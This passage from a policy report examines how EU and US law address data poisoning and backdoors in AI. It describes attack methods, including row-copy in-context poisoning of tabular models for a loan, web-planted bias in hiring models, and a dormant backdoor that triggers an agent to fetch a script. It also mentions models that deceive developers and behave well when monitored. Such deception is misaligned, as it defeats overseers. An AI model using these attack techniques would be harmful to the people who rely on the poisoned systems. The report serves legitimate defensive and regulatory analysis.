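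Article 10 requires the datasets for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider's data management must also cover where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. Records of these details would help an investigator, but the article doesn't mention attackers, and a dataset poisoned by a clean-label attack could meet its requirements because every label is correct. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed more than 180 people who work with data in the EU and found crucial gaps between their practices and what regulations require.

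Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. In practice, these are the largest models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

| Provision | Who must comply | Standard | Mentions poisoning? | Applies from |
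|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate to the circumstances and risks | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Free of errors as far as possible | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Adequate | No | August 2025 |

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Its security chapter is mainly about keeping outsiders from stealing or releasing a model. The chapter covers poisoning under insider threats and recommends measures that include checking training data for signs of tampering. Such checks would suit a case where an employee edits a dataset, but they are a poor fit for comments that a stranger posts on thousands of blogs, because nobody has tampered with the data after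 the developer collected it.

The Code also requires a developer to decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles, from the people who own a risk to those who provide assurance that the company is managing it. This division could help guard against poisoning if someone's job includes asking about the training data, but the Code doesn't make poisoning a separate responsibility.

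### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. A provider needs specific measures against poisoning only "where appropriate", and its security as a whole must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". According to the Act's explanatory notes, the right level of security also depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

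Suppose a company trains a system to sort job applications using 50,000 past hiring decisions. Restricting who can edit the data and logging every change costs little, and a regulator would surely expect the company to do both. The company could reasonably refuse to train 1,000 separate models and have them vote, because each would perform much worse than a single model. It is harder to say whether the law would require a backdoor scan, since the results are unreliable.

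No existing test can rule out every backdoor, so the duty can hardly be to guarantee a clean model. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, with stricter controls for greater risks. Regulators don't have to adopt them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

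Providers have some flexibility in where they put their defences. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, explains that the requirement applies to the whole AI system and not directly to the model inside it. A provider that can't rule out poisoning in a model could therefore limit what the system is allowed to do, or have a person check its decisions. This flexibility is sensible given how poor the detectors are, but it means a system could comply with the law while containing a backdoor.

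### What applies in December 2026

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27. It delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

Many systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, Article 15 may never apply to it. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, although retraining is one of the main ways poisoned data enters a system.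 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time. That description fits the provisions on poisoning, at least, because the amendments did not change the wording of Article 15.

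The amendments do point to another way to comply, through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law that sets security requirements for hardware and software. Most of that law applies from December 2027. An AI system that meets its requirements will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The requirements are general, so protection against poisoning will depend on how seriously the manufacturer considers poisoning in its risk assessment. The AI Act's explanatory notes mention it as one of the risks to assess.

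The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. If it lets those laws replace the Act's cybersecurity requirements for medical devices, the Act's explicit rule on poisoning could stop applying to those devices.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates and have applied since August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. On August 2, 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a developer over a few hundred planted web pages, the Commission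 would have to argue that failing to catch them made the model's cybersecurity inadequate.

### The missing standard

Companies usually comply with EU product rules by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following it creates a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who thinks the product breaks the law has to show why. A standard on poisoning could settle much of what "appropriate" means.

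The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that by then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

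ETSI, another European standards body, already has a baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code. It is more specific about poisoning than the AI Act and requires developers to document where they got public training data, on the grounds that they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends recording each web page's address and when it was copied, so that developers can check whether their data includes a poisoning attack reported later. For a Wikipedia page, where vandalism may last only minutes, the time could show whether the developer copied the poisoned version.

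The ETSI standard is voluntary and doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A provider could still cite it as evidence of good practice, and a regulator could ask why a provider had done less.

### A bank's table of past cases

The Act's definitions assume that a developer first trains a model on one set of data and then gives it new data to process. Tabular foundation models don't fit this pattern well. A developer trains one in advance, mostly on artificial tables, and a bank can then use it without training it on any loan data. For each new application, the model reads the bank's table of past cases and their outcomes and predicts the application's outcome.

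Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether someone who can edit the table could reverse a chosen prediction. The experiments used two current models, TabICL and TabPFN, and 30 public datasets with two possible outcomes per case. The table contained at most 2,400 rows. The simulated attacker needed no access to the model and replaced one to five randomly chosen rows with exact copies of the case being predicted, labelled with the wrong outcome.

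The table below shows the percentage of previously correct predictions that the attack reversed, first for TabICL and then for TabPFN. The last column shows how the Act treats each task.

| Dataset | One altered row | Two | Three | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 | 53 / 65 | 79 / 90 | 94 / 97 | – |
| Consumer credit | 3 / 15 | 20 / 39 | 90 / 73 | Yes |
| Card fraud | 55 / 63 | 93 / 100 | 100 / 100 | No |
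| Company bankruptcy | 65 / 70 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | No |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the category covers only the creditworthiness of individuals and exempts fraud detection. Article 15 therefore wouldn't apply to the two financial tasks on which altering a single row worked best.

When the copies had the correct outcome, they turned almost no correct predictions into wrong ones, so the false outcome caused the effect. The attack also barely changed the models' performance on other cases, so checking overall accuracy would not reveal it.

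TabPFN's output shows how one row can have so much influence. The model gives each row $j$ in the table a weight $a_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted probability of an outcome is the total weight of the rows with that outcome:

$$P(\text{wrong outcome}) = \sum_{j\,:\,\text{row } j \text{ has the wrong outcome}} a_j$$

In the cases that a single false copy reversed, the wrong outcome had an average weight of 11% before the attack. The copy received 31%, which was not enough to reverse the result by itself, but it also raised the weight of the genuine rows with that outcome to 45%, and together they outweighed the rest. With three copies, the false rows usually had most of the weight by themselves.

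Ordinary trained models can be just as vulnerable. One false row reversed 98.7% of predictions by a random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees, but only 1.8% by a logistic regression. But a trained model must be retrained before a false row can affect it, whereas a tabular foundation model that reads a live table uses the row in its next prediction, after which the attacker can delete it.

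### Training data or input data?

Suppose a loan officer wants a personal loan that the bank's model would refuse. Before applying, the officer overwrites three old cases with copies of the application, marked as repaid. The model approves the loan, and the officer restores the old cases that afternoon.

The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters. The three rows change no parameters, so they don't meet that definition. Input data is whatever a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which literally covers the table. But the rows also function like training data, because they are the examples the model uses to predict who will repay. Alparslan describes the table as lying between the two and leaves its legal category to lawyers.

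The category matters because Article 10 covers only data for training, validation and testing. If the table is input data, the provider could keep excellent records of the artificial tables used in training and still have no duty under that article to check the bank's own cases. The Act requires a deployer to ensure that input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, but three false rows among 2,400 would hardly make the table unrepresentative.

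If the table is training data, Article 10 applies, but an outside provider may never see a table that the bank updates daily. A bank that builds the system for its own use doesn't have this problem, because it is both provider and deployer.

Article 15 fits this case better. Its list of attacks, which is not exhaustive, includes inputs designed to make a model err, and that fairly describes the three rows. It is less clear whether the loan officer is an "unauthorised third party", because the officer works for the bank and has permission to edit the table. A regulator could argue that nobody had authorised the officer to falsify it, but a court might read the phrase more narrowly.

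Banks have a further duty that doesn't depend on any of these categories. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to them since January 2025 and requires them to protect the integrity of their data. This duty covers the table whether a model trains on it, reads it or doesn't use it at all.

Alparslan recommends restricting who can edit the table and recording exactly what the model read for each prediction. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but it doesn't expressly require a copy of the table. Without a copy, the bank could have a complete log of the application and the approval but no record of the three rows.

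A simple search for rows identical to the new case, run before each prediction, would also have caught the attack. In the experiments, this check found every false copy and raised an alarm for only 2% of cases when there was no attack. An attacker could evade it by changing the copies slightly, but Alparslan did not test how well the attack would then work.

### From the web page to the employer

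Responsibility is harder to assign when the poison passes through several companies. Suppose someone plants web text that teaches a language model to rate people lower if they mention a certain trade union. A developer trains a general-purpose model on the text, a software company adapts the model to sort job applications, and an employer uses the result. After a year, the employer notices that it has interviewed almost no members of the union.

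Whoever wrote the web text has no duties under the AI Act, which regulates those who supply and use AI. National law on fraud, defamation or computer misuse might apply, if anyone could identify the writer.

The model's developer has the training data, or at least had it. The Act requires the developer to document the data's type and origin and how it was filtered, and to publish a summary. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the largest web domains the developer copied from. If the poison came from comments on thousands of small blogs, the summary would probably not list any of those blogs. The developer could search the data for the union's name, but would also find a lot of honest writing about the union.

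The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 15 will apply to it. It knows its own data but not the developer's. It can test the finished system by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the union. A consistent gap would prove that the system treats members worse, but not that anyone poisoned the data, because the model could have learned the same bias from ordinary newspapers. For some purposes the origin doesn't matter, since the Act also requires providers to deal with any bias that leads to unlawful discrimination.

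The July amendments give the software company somewhat more leverage. The company and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and failing to do so can now lead to a fine. The requirement exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

Another amended rule covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider has to give them access for testing and tell them about known limitations and failures, though it can't disclose a backdoor it doesn't know about. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

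The employer sees only applications and scores. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It probably has the best chance of noticing the pattern first, but if it kept its logs only for the minimum six months, half the evidence would be gone.

Article 15 would not apply if the software company had made a shopping assistant or a general chatbot, because neither is normally high-risk. It also would not cover most coding agents, even if they ran an attacker's commands.

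### Unlearning as a way to comply

Under Article 15, providers are expected to resolve poisoning as well as prevent it. Marino and colleagues argue that machine unlearning could help, and they list countering poisoning among its six possible uses under the Act.

They don't think unlearning can remedy a breach of Article 10, because that article concerns the dataset. They also point out that the law doesn't settle whether a provider that repairs its dataset must also repair the models trained on the old version. If it must, unlearning could be much cheaper than retraining them from scratch.

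But the provider first has to find the poisoned examples. ETSI's recommended page records would help with this if someone exposed a network of websites and published its addresses. They would help much less in the union example, where the provider doesn't know who wrote the text or whether there was an attack.

Marino and colleagues suggest that finding some of the bad examples may be enough when the aim is to improve accuracy, since the provider only has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. However, measuring accuracy doesn't reveal whether a backdoor has been removed. A developer who found 200 of the documents in the 250-document study and retrained without them, leaving 50, would probably have removed that backdoor, since even 100 were too few to work. But a real developer wouldn't know how many poisoned documents there were.

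A developer that accepts requests to unlearn material gives attackers another way to manipulate its model. Marino and colleagues warn of malicious deletion requests. A company could, for example, report critical reviews of its products as poison and ask the developer to remove their influence.

### Compensation for an injury

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets them seek compensation for certain kinds of harm. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software counted as one.

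Suppose a company sells software that recommends doses of a blood thinner, and an attacker has added fake patient records to the software's training data. A patient takes the recommended dose and has a serious bleed. Under the directive, the patient has to prove that they were injured, that the software was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

Software is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding this. When a defect and an attacker's actions together cause the harm, the directive doesn't let the company reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the attacker. The company could try to recover the money from the attacker if it can find them.

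Few patients could prove that a dosing model is defective. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the model was defective if the company fails to comply, or if the patient shows that the model didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. Article 15 of the AI Act appears to be such a requirement, but it doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other rules, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

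A third route covers cases that are too complex to prove in the ordinary way. If the patient faces excessive difficulty proving a defect despite the disclosure, but shows that one is likely, the court presumes the defect. The court can presume the causal link on the same basis. The company may try to rebut either presumption. The patient may therefore not need to find the false records, and could instead show that the software gave dangerous doses to many similar people.

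The company's best defence may be that nobody could have found the problem. The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The test is objective, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence looks weak for the dosing software, because researchers published methods for finding such records years ago. It would be much stronger for a well-hidden backdoor in a large language model.

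The company remains liable if the poison came in through a later update under its control, even if the software was clean when it went on sale. The developer of a defective model inside the product can also be liable, as can a business that substantially modifies the product. The patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the result.

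The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The bank that lent money to the dishonest loan officer therefore has no claim under it, and neither does someone who was refused a loan because an attacker altered the table. They would have to sue under national law, where a claimant usually has to prove fault. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

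## American guidance and incident-reporting laws

The United States has no general federal law like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which will eventually require AI developers to guard against data poisoning. Instead, federal agencies publish voluntary guidance, and a few states require the largest developers to report serious incidents. The guidance helps only if people follow it, and developers can't report an attack until they notice it, which may take years if the attack planted a backdoor.

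### NIST on the limits of defences

NIST's main publication on poisoning is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences. It states that it creates no legal requirement, and it doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

Besides Microsoft's Tay, it describes two attacks on real systems. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that later messages would get through. Attackers also submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it would misclassify the whole family. The attackers relied on both systems continuing to learn from new submissions after release.

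Vassilev and colleagues say that most defences work poorly. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", and a mathematical result rules out a complete defence against attacks on a whole subgroup. Cleaning the training data works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it, so it is weakest against a careful attacker who poisons only a little.

Most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. Spectral signatures and one other method of searching the training data failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. One study found that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack.

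The field also lacks reliable benchmarks. Researchers test their defences under different assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. Many defences look strong until someone seriously tries to break them. The safest approach is to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its output can do, as Hu and colleagues recommend for command-line agents.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on AI agents. The public can comment until December 18.

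### Signed records and web data

The most detailed federal advice on protecting data is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI, CISA (the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and power companies. It is not binding, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" these organisations to review it.

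The guidance recommends a provenance database that people can add to but not alter. Each person who changes the data should sign the new version, and whoever uses the data should check its hash first. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, so the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in $2^{256}$. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. A file that was poisoned before it was signed will still pass both checks.

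The table applies the guidance to attacks from the other cases.

| Attack | Most relevant advice | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying expired domains and swapping the pictures | Publish a hash of each picture and discard downloads that don't match | Yes, if the downloader checks |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Copy articles in random order, or hold edits for review | Largely, but a hash of the finished snapshot would not help |
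| Posting comments on thousands of blogs | Trust only material that appears on many different sites | Probably not, because the comments do appear on many sites |
| A technician adding false scans to a hospital's data | Have people sign the data they add | No, but the signature would help identify the technician |
| A loan officer overwriting three rows for an afternoon | Keep a permanent log of changes | No, but the log would preserve the false rows |
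| Supplying a model with a hidden backdoor | Require the supplier to certify that it knows of no compromised data | No, if the supplier is dishonest or doesn't know |

Signed records are of little use for a web crawl, which has neither trusted editors nor an original version to hash. The agencies suggest relying instead on agreement between sites, for example by using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make the expired-domain attack more expensive but would do little against a marketing network that publishes hundreds of thousands of articles, since such networks aim to make a claim appear in many places.

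The agencies tell organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A hospital could follow this advice when training its own model, but not when buying a chatbot, because nearly all chatbots were trained on web crawls. For companies that build chatbots, the agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe precise methods.

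Some of the guidance is outdated. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but later the same year the 250-document study showed that this doesn't work against at least one kind of backdoor. It also suggests that a sudden change in a system's performance probably means an attack, while a gradual one is probably natural drift. But a backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone triggers it, and an attacker who feeds invented patients into hospital records over 18 months would cause a gradual one.

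### An unfinished profile and unknown compliance

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of this profile in December 2025. It covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI, so poisoning is only one of its concerns. NIST held working sessions in April and May 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

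The profile is voluntary, but the accounting firm KPMG expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care (*NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI*, 2026).

No one seems to have published a count of how many organisations follow any of this guidance, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Most of the volunteer-written download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined skipped even the basic hash check. Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers of the largest models publish key details of their data sources, so outsiders can't check whether those companies keep good records.

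### A dormant backdoor in a released model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a very large model in early 2027, and forty companies build products on it. Two years later, an engineer at the developer finds a backdoor. When a file path contains a certain company's name, the model outputs instructions for an agent to download and run a script from an unknown server. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the backdoor.

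California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. This threshold excludes most of the medical and financial models in the poisoning studies. The law's text, in the AGORA archive of AI laws (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report.

| Critical safety incident | Does the dormant backdoor qualify? |
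|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's parameters, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody has been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage | No, because there has been no harm |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, for the same reason |
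| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, because this model only waits for a trigger |

Only the last kind of incident requires no actual harm. It might include a backdoor that makes a model behave well whenever it detects monitoring, unless the developer discovers the deception in a test designed to elicit it.

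The developer therefore probably doesn't have to report the backdoor in California. If it did, it would have 15 days from the discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a dangerous backdoor that nobody has used may not trigger it.

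Using the backdoor might not make it reportable either. If an attacker destroyed $900 million worth of the companies' data without injuring anyone, the damage would apparently fall below the threshold. If one person died, the duty to report could depend on whether planting text on the web counts as an "unauthorized modification" of the model's parameters. The developer itself changed the parameters by training on text it had chosen to collect. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under "loss of control", which the law doesn't define.

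New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopts some of California's key definitions, so it probably wouldn't cover the dormant backdoor either. Both states ask for the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI, which publishes information for the insurance industry, says private parties cannot sue under the New York law.

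The forty companies will have adapted the model in different ways, and the developer may know little about the adapted versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a signing statement in which New York's governor addressed this problem. Under the statement, a developer that reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated company modified may describe the limits of its knowledge.

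Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could at least ask whether a developer had looked for backdoors, while a reporting deadline applies only after someone has found one. If a backdoor were discovered after two years, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would reduce the total delay before it was reported from 745 days to 733.

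### Warning the forty companies

California's reporting rules don't require a developer to warn the companies that built on its model. Those companies are also unlikely to learn about a backdoor from the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but it will combine the reports and leave out names.

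The developer's contracts may require it to warn customers, and it has a good reason to do so anyway if it wants to keep them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, which could include an assurance to customers that leaves out a sufficiently dangerous backdoor.

Federal agencies recommend more openness, but for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), advises developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A footnote classes actions caused by an intentional backdoor as instructed, because they come from an attacker. If the agent ran the attacker's script, the result could be an ordinary cybersecurity incident,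 but the backdoor would not count as the main cause of a control incident.

Some of the practices would still help. Letting agents connect only to approved addresses would block the script, and keeping evidence would help an investigator. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### Why a poisoned model is hard to patch

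Software companies have an established way to handle a dormant flaw. The person who finds it usually tells the maker privately, and the maker prepares a patch. The flaw gets a public identifier in a catalogue called CVE, along with a list of affected versions. A hospital can then search its computers for those versions and install the patch, even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

A patch can fix ordinary software by replacing a few faulty lines of code, but a backdoor may be spread across parameters that the model also needs for other work. The repair methods in the TrojAI programme worked poorly on language models. The developer could retrain the model without the poisoned data, but would have to find that data first. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that organisations often can't inspect a model's parameters for flaws as they can inspect open-source code.

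If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can block the trigger or switch every customer to a clean version. These measures are the nearest equivalent to a patch and would fit the approach of updating a system continuously after release, which NIST (2026) supported in June with a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

Downloaded models are much harder to fix because the developer can't recall the copies. Each of the forty companies would have to repeat its fine-tuning on a clean version and test the result. A public list of hashes would identify exact copies of the original model, but not the companies' versions, because fine-tuning changes the file and therefore its hash.

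Publishing the trigger would let the companies filter it out of their agents' input, but it would also show attackers how to use the backdoor. Software makers have the same problem and usually withhold details until a patch is ready. For a downloaded model, though, there may never be a patch that works for everyone.

Public registers of AI incidents don't fill this gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes incidents that have caused harm from hazards that plausibly could. A dormant backdoor counts as a hazard, but the OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so someone would have to make the backdoor public first. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, also depends largely on published reports. MITRE's ATLAS describes attack techniques and includes case studies such as the one about VirusTotal. A company can't use any of these to check whether anyone has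 found a backdoor in the exact model file it uses.

### Voluntary advice or binding rules

Critics of the American approach argue that it requires too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risks. Voluntary guidance is weaker still, because a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless a law or contract refers to it. Poisoning often harms people other than the developer, such as the customers of a company that downloaded the model, so the developer may have too little reason to spend money on prevention.

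Defenders reply that it is too early to require particular methods. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's strategy as starting with transparency and gathering the evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology". If Congress had made the advice about adding clean data compulsory in May 2025, for example, developers might still be spending money on a defence that does little against some backdoors.

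But waiting for better methods could also slow their development. Vassilev and colleagues observe that other industries use formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has certain properties) mainly where regulations require it. It is expensive, so few companies adopt it voluntarily. If the same is true of defences against poisoning, they may stay immature unless companies are required to use them.

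SB 53 already gives voluntary advice some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice, and they must comply with it. A developer that promised in its framework to check the hashes of its training data would break the law if it didn't, though it could avoid that risk by promising less.

The argument that methods are immature is also much weaker against a duty to disclose. A law could require developers to warn customers about any backdoor they find, without prescribing how to look for one. It would have to give developers time to prepare a fix and let them keep the trigger confidential. But such a law might discourage developers from looking, since a company that never scans its models has nothing to disclose.
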